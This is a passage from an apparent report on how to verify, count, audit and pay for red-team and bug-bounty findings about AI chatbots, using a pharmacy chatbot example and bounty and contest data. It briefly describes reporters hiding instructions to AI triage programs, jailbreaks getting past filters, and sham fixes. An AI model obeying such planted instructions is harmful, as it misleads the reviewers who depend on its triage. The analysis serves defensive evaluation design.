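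Logs miss prompts that testers try elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model such as OLMo, try 1,000 prompts in private, and enter only the 20 that worked. The reviewer can address this by rerunning the tester's prompts along with new ones of the same kind.

A reviewer needs to try a reported prompt more than once, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If a prompt produces a dangerous dose 5% of the time, a reviewer who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing a safe answer. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing only safe answers is still about 60%. The reviewer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

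A reviewer who can't reproduce a failure can't conclude that the tester made it up. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce after the developer fixes it. Logs should therefore record the date, the model version and the settings. The developer can also look up the original conversation in its own records, which is better evidence of the tester's honesty than a new attempt to reproduce the failure.

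### How much a form should ask

Requiring more detail makes reports easier to check but makes people less likely to submit them. The amount of detail requested varies widely across the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, four of them compulsory, while MITRE's AI incident form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory.

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues designed, has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine what the form asks next, so a pharmacist who reports an innocent dosing error doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them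 to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The optional fields cover details that reviewers need but often don't get. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the reporter's location. Of these details, most forms have a specific field only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has made the flaw public, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only two of the twelve forms include this question.

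This design should help honest people who have little time, but it is less likely to stop padding, because a chatbot can fill in 30 fields almost as easily as six. A long form could even make the problem worse by discouraging the pharmacist but not the person with a chatbot. Requiring evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as a conversation that matches the developer's own records, filters out padding better than asking more questions.

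FLARE-AI can also send one report to several developers and databases at once. This saves the reporter from filling in several forms, but anyone who adds up the recipients' totals could count the same flaw more than once. The reports have a standard machine-readable format, which should make duplicates easier to match. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, but they leave the system's effects on reporting rates and triage speed to future research.

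### When one weakness gets one identifier

Software security has detailed rules for counting the weaknesses described in a set of reports. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August and apply to the organisations that issue CVE identifiers. The main test is whether someone could fix each problem independently of the others.

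| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two problems that someone could fix independently | Two |
| A problem that occurs only when another one does | One for both |
| Doubt about whether two problems are independently fixable | One |
| Several products that share the same vulnerable code | One |
| Several products with the same kind of problem but no shared code | One for each product |
| Doubt about whether the products share code | One for each product |
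| A fix that leaves part of the problem in place | A new one or the existing one, at the issuer's discretion |

The rules favour assigning one identifier when an issuer can't decide whether two problems are separate, which makes it harder to split one problem into several. But they also favour assigning an identifier when the issuer can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, so that people can discuss it. Someone who wants a long list of identifiers therefore has a better chance by reporting several doubtful problems than by splitting one real problem.

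Padding is easier under the rule on shared code. If two companies keep their code secret, outsiders may not know that both products contain the same faulty component, so one weakness can receive two identifiers. Under the rules, issuers can merge or split identifiers later, when they know more, and should ask whether the person requesting an identifier has already made the same request elsewhere.

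Most AI red-team findings never reach the CVE system. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, false statements by a model and other problems with a model's behaviour from its policy on CVE identifiers, and it generally issues no identifiers for problems on its own servers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that when an attacker extracts training data, the model is behaving as expected and the surrounding system has to provide the protection. A developer can borrow the CVE rules to count behavioural flaws, but it has no outside authority to decide whether 200 jailbreaks are one flaw or fifty.

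### Counting flaws in a model that is retrained

For ordinary software, the CVE test roughly amounts to counting one finding per fix. This is harder to apply when a developer fixes a model by retraining it on examples of good answers, because one round of training may correct dangerous doses, insults and invented court cases at once. If the pharmacy counted training rounds, it would record these three problems as one.

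That would misread the rule, under which problems are different findings if someone *could* fix them independently. The pharmacy could train the chatbot on correct doses without doing anything about insults, so the wrong doses and the insults are different findings even if it fixes both in the same week.

How far a correction spreads is harder to judge. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous doses for 50 drugs when their names are misspelled. If the pharmacy puts a spelling corrector in front of the model, it may fix all 50 failures, which suggests they came from one flaw. If the pharmacy retrains the model instead, the model may learn the right answers for the drugs in the training examples and keep failing on the others, which suggests up to 50 flaws.

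The pharmacy could test whether the reports share one flaw by retraining the model on 25 of the drugs and checking the other 25. If the failures disappear there too, it can reasonably count one flaw. If they remain, a single entry marked "fixed" would hide them. But the result also depends on how well the pharmacy trains the model, so a less skilled developer could count many flaws where a skilled one would count one. It makes sense to group reports by suspected cause at first and correct the groups once the developer has tried a fix.

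Similar prompts don't always have the same cause, either. Security teams classify causes with a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. According to its entry on prompt injection, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a jailbreak may have a different root cause.

Under the CVE rules, an issuer also should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific error. Applying this rule to chatbot safety filters would stop people from claiming a new finding for every phrase a filter misses. The wrongly configured filter at DEF CON would still count, but only as one finding, however many jailbreaks it let through. But a developer could call any filter inherently imperfect and so dismiss a pattern that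 deserved attention.

### Auditing a large batch

Reviewers can't always reproduce every report. Suppose a testing firm delivers 1,000 findings at $100 each, and 100 of them (10%) are invented. If the pharmacy checks 30 chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one invented finding is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

This works because the invented findings are common. If only 1% were invented, a sample of 30 would include an invented finding just 26% of the time, and the pharmacy would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of including one. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fake. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 96% to 79%. The pharmacy must choose the sample after the firm has delivered the whole batch, because otherwise the firm could do good work only on the findings that will be checked.

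Catching fake findings achieves little without a penalty. The firm gains $10,000 from its 100 invented findings. A sample of 30 contains three of them on average, so if the pharmacy only refuses to pay for those, the firm loses $300 and keeps $9,700. To remove the expected gain, the penalty for the whole batch has to be at least about $10,440, which is $10,000 divided by the chance of being caught.

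But honest firms make mistakes. If 2% of an honest firm's findings turn out to be wrong, a sample of 30 will contain at least one of them 45% of the time. The pharmacy can protect the firm by tolerating one or two bad findings, though it then needs a higher penalty:

| When the penalty applies | Honest firm with 2% wrong | Firm with 10% invented | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 bad finding in 30 | 45% | 96% | $10,440 |
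| At least 3 bad findings in 30 | 2% | 59% | $17,000 |

A fixed penalty fails if the firm cheats on a larger scale. With 200 invented findings, the firm gains $20,000, so it could pay either penalty in the table and still make a profit. The pharmacy can avoid this by charging a penalty for each fake found in the sample. Each finding has a 3% chance of being sampled, so the penalty per fake has to be at least $100 ÷ 0.03, or about $3,300. That is harsh for an honest mistake, so the pharmacy should charge it only for findings it can show were invented, such as a transcript of a conversation the chatbot never had.

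This kind of audit does not detect splitting. If the firm reports 50 misspelled drug names as 50 findings, each has a genuine transcript and will pass the audit. The pharmacy has to group the findings before it counts or pays for them.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A count of findings doesn't tell the pharmacy how many flaws remain. Two teams that search independently can provide an estimate, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 30 findings are 30% of the total:

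estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain.

Splitting ruins this estimate. Suppose the first team divides each of its flaws into two findings and reports 80. If the pharmacy matches each of the second team's findings to only one of the first team's, the overlap stays at 12 and the estimate doubles:

80 × 30 ÷ 12 = 200

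The pharmacy would think that about 102 flaws remained, although neither team had learned anything new. A team that wanted a bigger budget could use this estimate to argue for more testing. Invented findings also raise the estimate, because the other team can't find them. Someone outside both teams should therefore check and group the findings on each list before comparing the lists.

The method can also go wrong when teams are honest, because it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose a chatbot has 50 easy flaws, of which each team finds 60%, and 150 hard ones, of which each finds 4%. Each team would find about 36 flaws, with about 18 in common, so the method would estimate a total of about 71 flaws instead of the actual 200. The estimate is also too low when teams use the same tools or share notes.

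With only 12 shared findings, chance also affects the estimate. In the example with an estimate of 100, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130, even if all the assumptions hold. The estimate is more useful as a warning that many flaws remain than as a number to use in a target.

### Planted bugs

A developer can test a red team by planting known flaws for it to find. If the pharmacy plants ten flaws in a test copy of its chatbot and the team finds six, its detection rate is 60%. The team can't raise this rate by padding its report, because the pharmacy counts only the flaws on its own list. The rate may still overstate the share of real flaws the team finds, since planted flaws are often easier to spot.

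Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, studied how planted bugs can also attract more people to a bug bounty. Researchers deciding whether to join don't know if there is anything to find. A planted bug certainly exists, and the company can make it easy to find, so the same prize money gives them more reason to join. While they look for it, they may find real bugs.

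In their mathematical model, each researcher knows what a search would cost her and joins if she expects to earn more. One of their examples, scaled here to dollars, has two researchers whose costs are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists. If it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The bug is worth $2,000 to the company, which has $500 for prizes.

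| | All prize money on the real bug | Some on an easy planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher joins | $121 | $222 |
| Chance that each researcher joins | 12% | 22% |
| Chance that someone finds the real bug, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Company's expected gain after prizes | $88 | $111 |

The company gains 26% more by moving about a third of its prize money to the planted bug. With a budget above about $940, it could attract enough researchers without a planted bug. Planted bugs are therefore most useful to a company that has little prize money, values real bugs highly and has good reason to think they exist. Gersbach and colleagues also prove that one planted bug is enough, because several bugs of varying difficulty attract researchers less efficiently than a single easy one.

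The result depends on the strong assumption that researchers decide only whether to join, and that anyone who joins has a fixed chance of finding each bug. A real researcher could find the easy planted bug, collect the prize and leave. If many did that, the company would pay for participation and get little searching.

The model also leaves out invalid reports, so it doesn't show that planted bugs reduce padding. Gersbach and colleagues separately suggest that a company could give priority to reports from people who found the planted bug. They cite 2017 research in which less than 25% of submissions on major bounty platforms were valid. Finding the bug would show that a person had examined the product, which many senders of chatbot-written reports haven't done. But people could share the bug's location, and a newcomer who sent one excellent report without finding the bug might have to wait.

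Researchers also need proof that the company planted the bug. Otherwise, it could claim to have planted a real bug and pay the smaller prize, or advertise a planted bug that didn't exist. To prevent this, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment to the planted bug before the contest. The commitment keeps the bug's details secret until the company reveals them afterwards, when anyone can check that they haven't changed. A notary could serve the same purpose.

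### Reviewers' costs, mistakes and interests

All these checks take reviewers' time, and those who benefit from a product don't always pay for it. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) include calls for organisations that depend on open-source software to contribute more money, expertise and tools. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that vulnerability analysts disagree about how daunting the problem is.

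Reviewers also need to understand the subject of a report, or they will tend to accept impressive-sounding nonsense or reject valid reports. The DEF CON judges had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous and whether legal advice was wrong, and they consulted legal experts. Sometimes the harm depended on the user's intentions or on local law. McGregor and colleagues think a company should consider forbidding any use of its system for which it can't judge reports.

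Companies rarely check whether they have wrongly rejected reports, though they can do so with the same kind of sample. If 10% of a large pile of rejections are wrong, a second reviewer who checks 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Without this check, a strict reviewer can look efficient while rejecting reports of serious flaws.

A reviewer's employer often has an interest in the result. The DEF CON judges came from OLMo's developer and an organisation that worked on its safety programme, though volunteers helped participants argue their case. The CVE rules deal with this conflict by checking a company's denials more strictly than its admissions. Other issuers should normally accept a company's statement that its product has a vulnerability. But if the company refuses to issue an identifier for a publicly known problem, or doesn't answer within 72 hours,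 a higher body has to decide whether the vulnerability exists.

This makes it harder for a company to keep its count low, but does little to stop one that wants a high count. An AI developer that advertises how many flaws its red team has found would need an outside reviewer who is free to lower the number.

### Using AI for triage

AI programs could take over some of this work, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more about what people expect of them than how well they perform. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies would issue identifiers for vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' software. The companies would have to provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and check for duplicates.

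The pilot encourages companies to use language models to judge whether a vulnerability matters in practice. One suggested prompt has the model judge whether the conditions for an attack are "guaranteed or even likely". The company should not issue an identifier if a product is open to attack only in an unsupported installation or one with no real security relevance. The document does not report any results.

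Anthropic's scanner labelled many ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities. This gives some reason for caution about using software for triage, which depends on telling the two apart. The evidence is indirect, because a program designed for triage might do better.

If an AI triage program is right 90% of the time and 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, it passes on 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones. Reviewers then read 140 reports instead of 1,000 but miss five real flaws. That may be acceptable for a team that can't read 1,000 reports anyway, provided that the five aren't the most serious ones.

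The 90% may fall once reporters adapt. If the program wrongly passes 10% of bad reports and judges each version independently, someone who has a chatbot rewrite a bad report ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one version through. A reporter could also hide instructions to the program in the report's text, as contestants hid instructions in the emails and web pages that AI agents read.

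The pharmacy would take less risk if it used the program for mechanical work, such as running each submitted prompt 100 times, recording how often the chatbot fails, and suggesting which reports belong together. A reporter can't change those failure rates by writing a more persuasive report. People would still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous. They could read the reports with the highest failure rates first without automatically rejecting the rest.

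## How should payments and targets be designed?

Reviewers can reject invented and duplicate findings, but the pharmacy still has to decide what to pay for the rest. It needs a payment rule that makes padding unprofitable without driving away honest testers.

### Higher rewards at Google

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, after hardly changing them since 2013. The highest posted reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive products changed little. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares bugs Google accepted in the 18 months before the change with those it accepted in the six months after, a total of 957 bugs. All six authors work at Google.

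| | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The number of reports that Google's reviewers labelled "high merit", meaning of exceptional quality, more than tripled, while the total number of reports rose by 37%. Bugs in the most sensitive products went from about one every three months to more than three a month. Two other Google programmes that left their posted rewards unchanged had no significant increase.

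The evidence that the new rewards had an effect is stronger for the most valuable bugs than for the total. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines before and after July 2024 and measured the jump between them, which helps to separate the effect of the rewards from existing growth. For all bugs, the estimated jump was 10 a month, with a 95% range from -8 to 28, so it could have been zero. For bugs in the most sensitive products, it was 2.3 a month and statistically significant. When they left out Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme in October 2024, the total no longer rose, but high-merit bugs and bugs in the most sensitive products still increased.

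These increases are based on small counts, such as 27 high-merit bugs before the change and 28 after it. Google's reviewers assign the labels, and the new reward table describes its top categories differently from the old one, so a change in labelling could account for part of the increases.

The higher rewards didn't bring in more newcomers each month. They seem to have attracted a few very productive ones, and people already in the programme turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals choose work based on what it pays, while people who happen to find a bug when using Google's products report it for almost any reasonable reward.

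Google paid a lot for the improvement. Its monthly spending on rewards, calculated as the number of bugs times the average reward, rose from about $53,000 before the change to $202,000 after it. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That may be a good price for finding a flaw that exposes millions of accounts, but it would be too much for finding a misspelled drug name.

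The study can't show what happened to padding, because it counts only accepted bugs, with duplicates removed, and most reports never lead to one. Worthless reports to Google could have doubled after July 2024 without changing these figures. The data also end before 2025, when chatbot-written reports became common. The pharmacy could reasonably conclude that paying more for important flaws brings in more of them, but it would still need a way to keep out worthless reports.

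### Reputation, limits and deposits

HackerOne has used two rules to limit poor reports. Its signal requirement admits only people with a high enough share of valid reports, and its rate limiter caps how many reports a person can send in a given period. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (O'Hare and Shepherd, 2020) says HackerOne had some success with both, citing 2016 work by Laszka and colleagues, but gives no figures.

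Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled who checks a report. In their model, a researcher checks her own work before sending it only if the rules make it worthwhile. A simple example (not theirs) shows why. Suppose a tester has a suspected flaw with a 20% chance of being real, the reward is $500, and a proper check would take $30 worth of her time. If she sends the report unchecked, she can expect $100. If she checks first and reports only a real flaw, she can expect $70, so she leaves the checking to whoever receives the report.

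Now suppose that she loses an amount c for each invalid report. Sending the report unchecked is then worth $100 − 0.8c, so checking is better once c exceeds $37.50. The loss can be damage to her reputation, a used-up place under a submission limit, or a forfeited deposit.

A loss of reputation matters most to people who already have one. It means little to someone who can open a new account, and it can be harsh on beginners. Suppose the pharmacy shuts out anyone with fewer than two valid reports among their first five:

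| Reporter | Share of reports that are valid | Chance of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled tester | 60% | 9% |
| Honest beginner | 30% | 53% |
| Sender of chatbot-written reports | 5% | 98% |

The rule works well against the chatbot user until he returns under another name. It may also drive away beginners, some of whom would have become skilled. The most productive participant in the DEF CON bounty began with jailbreaks that the judges rejected.

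Testers can also exploit a good record. If the pharmacy requires half of a tester's reports to be valid, someone with 40 valid reports and no invalid ones can send 40 worthless reports without falling below that share. The pharmacy can reduce this problem by counting only each tester's last ten or twenty reports.

The pharmacy can limit submissions without judging anyone's honesty. If each new account can have only one report under review at a time, 50 new accounts can have at most 50 reports waiting. But a newcomer who finds five serious flaws in a day would have to wait to report four of them, and the chatbot could go on giving dangerous advice in the meantime. The pharmacy could lift the limit after a person's first valid report and let anyone mark one report as urgent, with a longer ban for misuse.

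A deposit returned only for valid reports charges people for sending bad ones. In the earlier curl example, a chatbot-written report was worth an average of $11.50 to its sender, so a $12 deposit would wipe out the gain. An honest researcher who was right half the time would lose an average of $6 per report in deposits, against an expected reward of $575.

But a deposit's effect depends on how likely people think they are to succeed. Someone who trusts a chatbot and thinks the report has a 50% chance of success also expects $575, so he will risk $12. He might learn after several losses, but by then reviewers will have read several bad reports. Deposits also exclude people who can't easily make international payments, and a company that keeps the money has another reason to reject reports. A company that uses deposits should send forfeited ones to a charity or another third party.

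O'Hare and Shepherd propose having other hackers check each report by trying to reproduce it, with a reward whatever they conclude. This would reduce the company's workload, but they warn that a checker could approve a friend's bad report, or reject a stranger's good one and submit it as their own. They had not tested the idea.

### Sharing a reward among duplicates

Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, put the share of duplicate reports in bounty programmes at 30% to 40%. Racing to be first encourages hasty reports, and O'Hare and Shepherd point out that a second, more useful report of the same flaw may earn nothing.

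Contests that audit the code of blockchain programs share the reward instead. If n people report the same flaw, a common rule gives each of them:

B × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

B is 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one, and the points determine each person's share of a fixed prize fund. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives two finders of a high-severity flaw 4.5 points each and three 2.7 each, which fits the formula. Code4rena, the company that introduced these contests, used to apply the same rule, judging by the examples in its *Historical info*. Its current rules, in *Awarding*, replace 0.9 with 0.85.

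Dividing by n removes the race to be first. The factor of 0.9 is meant to stop one person from reporting the same flaw from several accounts. Without it, a sole finder with two accounts would still receive the full reward, in two halves. The table shows one person's total for a high-severity flaw, before the 30% bonus that Code4rena adds for the best report.

| Other people who found the flaw | One account, factor 0.9 | Two accounts, factor 0.9 | One account, factor 0.85 | Two accounts, factor 0.85 |
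|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8.5 |
| One | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.25 | 4.82 |
| Two | 2.7 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 3.07 |

The rule works only for a flaw that nobody else has found. Drastic Watermelon (2025) pointed out in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* that a person with one rival can use a second account to raise their own take from 4.5 points to 5.4, which reduces the honest rival's take from 4.5 to 2.7.

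A lower factor would prevent this. With r rivals and a factor d, a second account multiplies a person's points by:

2d × (r + 1) ÷ (r + 2)

For one rival, this is greater than 1 whenever d is above 0.75, so both 0.9 and 0.85 fail. A second account is unprofitable against any number of rivals only if d is 0.5 or less. Two honest finders would then get only 2.5 points each, and three would get 0.83 each. Testers would have good reason to avoid any flaw that others were likely to find, even if it was the most dangerous one in the program.

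Cheating is still risky under the current rules, because a tester may not know whether a rival has found the same flaw. If she has at most one rival, a second account pays on average when the chance of a rival is above 53% at a factor of 0.9, or above 73% at 0.85, so Code4rena's change helps. But some contests judge reports while the contest is still running, so she may learn that someone else has found the flaw before she decides whether to use a second account. Organisers can prevent this by keeping duplicates secret until the deadline.

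The trick also requires a second identity, because Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treats repeated submissions from one person or team as a single submission when it divides the points. Identity checks would make cheating harder but would lose researchers who prefer to stay anonymous. Drastic Watermelon shows that the trick can be profitable in theory, but gives no evidence of how often people use it.

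AgentArena's *Reward Distribution*, which covers contests between AI programs that audit code, gives a high-severity finding a weight of 16 and subtracts 1 for each duplicate. If the finders split the remaining weight equally, a person with one rival would raise their share from 7.5 to 9.33 by submitting the finding from two accounts. That 24% gain is larger than the 20% gain under the 0.9 rule, and AI programs can produce duplicates with very little effort.

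None of these formulas stops a tester from splitting one flaw into two reports, because reports accepted as different flaws don't share a reward. Judges first have to group the reports correctly. CodeHawks, another contest platform, treats reports with the same root cause as duplicates.

Code4rena also limits what people can earn from minor findings. Each participant puts all their minor findings into one report, and only the three best reports win money. For a time, it reserved the first hour of each contest for automated tools, then excluded the best tool's findings from the rewards. It has since stopped doing this, but an AI developer could do something similar by running its own automated attacks before a bounty opens and paying only for flaws those attacks missed.

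Some of Code4rena's other rewards still depend on counts. It sets aside 10% of the main prize fund for whoever finds the most unique flaws and another 10% for whoever finds the most valid ones, with more weight on serious flaws in both cases. Someone close to first place therefore has an extra reason to argue that one flaw should count as two.

### Accuracy in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a penalty for wrong submissions. In its final, in 2025, seven teams entered programs that searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. The official scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) multiplies a team's points on each piece of software by:

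1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. A submission that proves a vulnerability exists earns two points, falling to one by the deadline. A team with ten early proofs and nothing else would therefore have 20 points before the penalty:

| Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Accuracy | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
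| 10 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.94 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 15 | 40% | 0.87 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 0.68 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.34 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 0.19 | 3.7 |

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the penalty starts gently and then grows because the organisers wanted to discourage spam while leaving teams free to experiment.

The penalty is small enough that many guesses are still worth making. If the team in the example has made no mistakes, one wrong guess lowers its score by about a thousandth of a point, while a correct one adds two points. The penalty discourages guessing most when about 40% of submissions are correct. Even then, another guess is worth making if it has more than about an 11% chance of being right.

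That was reasonable in this contest because a computer could test each proof by running it and checking whether the software crashed. It would work badly for the pharmacy if a person had to spend an hour on each finding, because a tester whose guesses were right 12% of the time would take more than eight hours of review for each real flaw. The pharmacy could instead multiply the tester's score by r itself. A tester with ten correct findings and no mistakes would then need almost an even chance of being right before another guess was worth making.

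Applying the multiplier separately to each program also lets a team guess without penalty on any program where it has found nothing, because it has no points there to lose. A penalty based on all of a team's submissions would prevent this, but a few bad guesses on one program would then reduce the reward for good work on another.

The AIxCC rules treat duplicates more leniently than mistakes. A second working proof of the same vulnerability earns nothing but doesn't reduce accuracy. Teams therefore can't gain by submitting variants, and they don't have to worry that an honest variant will hurt their score.

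Teams could also win points by stating which proof and repair belonged together. A correct pair could earn up to four points and an incorrect one could lose up to four, so teams had reason to claim a pair only when they were more than 50% sure of it. The pharmacy could use similar scoring to encourage testers to group their own findings. It would have to allow only one reward per flaw, as AIxCC did, or testers could create variants just to group them.

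In the AIxCC finals, repairing a vulnerability earned up to six points, three times as much as proving it existed. To count, the repair had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had produced from that vulnerability. Trail of Bits, one of the competitors, argued in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rule encourages teams to fix the underlying cause instead of blocking one particular input.

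Even so, the organisers added rules against sham repairs, such as deleting every instruction that releases memory because one of them releases it twice. They admitted they could not rule out loopholes in the scoring, and reserved the right to disqualify teams that exploited them. A company that runs a bounty needs a similar rule, but should limit it to clear abuse, because a vague ban on "gaming" would let the company refuse to pay anyone.

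DARPA reported that the teams found 54 of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities. These are good results, but they don't show how much padding the multiplier prevented, because there was no similar contest without it.

### Paying for something other than reports

The pharmacy could avoid paying for reports altogether. Each alternative removes one reason to pad a count, but creates a different weakness.

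| What the pharmacy pays for or measures | What it discourages | Main cost | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing | Variants written for money | It pays even if the tester finds nothing | Work slowly or overstate the hours |
| A general bypass of the chatbot's safeguards | Single lucky prompts | Few people can win | Tune the method to the test questions |
| Expert hours needed to find a failure | Reports of trivial variants | Good experts are expensive | Choose weak experts or leave out failed searches |
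| Coverage of a test plan | Repeated tests of one easy area | Flaws outside the plan go unnoticed | Run one careless test for each item |
| Fixes completed | Reports of flaws nobody needs to repair | The tester depends on the developer's schedule | Make many narrow or harmful fixes |

If the pharmacy pays testers for their time, it can check the testing log to see whether they tried varied attacks or sent much the same prompt all day. It should judge the quality of the testing from the log rather than set a minimum number of prompts, which would create another quota.

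A bounty for a general bypass might pay $20,000 for one method that gets dangerous doses for at least 45 of 50 drugs. The list has to stay secret, or testers could prepare a separate trick for each drug. The all-or-nothing rule also gives someone whose method works on 40 drugs a reason to keep it quiet until it works on 45, which leaves the pharmacy unaware of a serious flaw in the meantime. The prize may also be less attractive than it looks, since a tester with a 5% chance of winning after 100 hours of work can expect to earn $10 an hour on average. Smaller payments for partial success would encourage earlier reports, but would also bring back some of the reward for minor findings.

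The expert hours needed to find a failure give some indication of how hard a chatbot is to attack, as long as the calculation includes the hours of experts who find nothing. Suppose three experts each find a failure, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and two more give up after 100 hours each. The successful searches took an average of 20 hours, but dividing all 260 hours by the three failures found gives about 87. A testing firm could quote 20 hours to look skilled, and a developer could quote 87 to make its chatbot look safe.

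A test that finds no failures still needs careful interpretation. After 200 hours without a failure, the true rate could be as high as one every 67 hours, at 95% confidence, even if a failure was equally likely in every hour. A developer can also lengthen the time without a failure by banning useful tools or choosing experts who have never attacked a chatbot. The test report should therefore describe who took part and which tools they could use.

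A test plan makes it easier to see what a red team has neglected. The pharmacy might list 50 drugs, four kinds of misspelling and five kinds of question, for 1,000 combinations. A tester could reach 100% coverage with one prompt for each, but would probably miss failures that occur only occasionally. The plan should therefore set a number of attempts for each combination. It should also leave some time for tests that aren't on the list, because the people who wrote the plan won't have thought of every flaw.

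Paying for completed fixes gives the pharmacy a safer chatbot and not just a longer list of problems, but a bad fix can also meet that target. A developer could stop every dangerous dose by making the chatbot refuse all questions about medicine, which would be the equivalent of AIxCC's deleted memory instructions. The pharmacy can detect this by testing each fix with attacks the developer hasn't seen and with ordinary questions the chatbot should still answer. The person who finds a flaw should also get some payment when reviewers confirm it, since she can't control how long the repair takes.

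### Rules for different organisations

For an internal red team, a salary without a quota is usually the best arrangement. The team's manager can see how people work, so she doesn't need to infer their effort from a count. She could read a sample of the logs each month, ask what the team had learned, and occasionally plant a flaw to see whether anyone found it. A lazy tester could still do little between checks, but that costs the pharmacy one salary, whereas a quota can push the whole team into writing variants. (Quotas have a better case as a temporary way to get other staff into the habit of reporting problems.)

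A contractor is harder to observe and may want to do as little as possible for the fee. The pharmacy could pay for an agreed number of expert days, require a test plan and complete logs, and hold back part of the fee until it had audited the findings. A modest bonus for serious flaws would make sense if someone outside the firm decided which reports described the same flaw. The contract should define a finding by its cause and not promise a particular number of findings.

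A fixed quota is especially unreasonable in a long contract. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne and found that the rate of valid discoveries fell over time, roughly in proportion to 1/t⁰·⁴. On that curve, the rate after ten weeks is about 40% of the rate after one week, and after a year it is about 20%. A testing firm with a constant monthly quota would therefore have more and more reason to pad its findings.

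The decline is partly due to researchers leaving for newer programmes where discoveries were easier, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. New code or better tools can reverse it, as curl's experience in 2026 shows. Still, if a contractor finds fewer flaws in the tenth month, the client shouldn't assume that the testers have become lazy or that the product is nearly free of flaws.

An open bounty can't easily pay strangers by the hour, so it has to pay for results. It should probably offer a large reward for serious or systematic flaws, a small, capped one for useful single examples, and nothing extra for variants. Limiting how many unreviewed reports a new account can have would protect reviewers while hindering beginners less than a strict reputation threshold. Sharing the reward among people who independently find the same flaw would discourage hasty reports, but only with reasonable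 identity checks. The company should also decide in advance how many reports it can review and when it will pause the bounty. Removing the rewards may not be enough to reduce the number of reports, since curl received even more after it stopped paying.

A regulator has different aims and can't use the same payments. It needs to hear about serious harm whether or not the company thinks the report will be useful, so it should specify the events that require a report and penalise companies that conceal them. It should not reward a high or a low number of reports. Fines large enough to make companies report everything can make the important cases hard to find, while a public ranking by number of incidents encourages companies to find reasons not to report.

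The regulator can discourage worthless reports by returning those that lack essential details and charging companies that repeatedly file them. It should publish report totals alongside each system's usage and mark any year in which the definitions changed. Companies could still understate harm or overstate usage, so the regulator would need to compare their reports with complaints, court cases and a sample of their internal records.

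### Separate records for learning and pay

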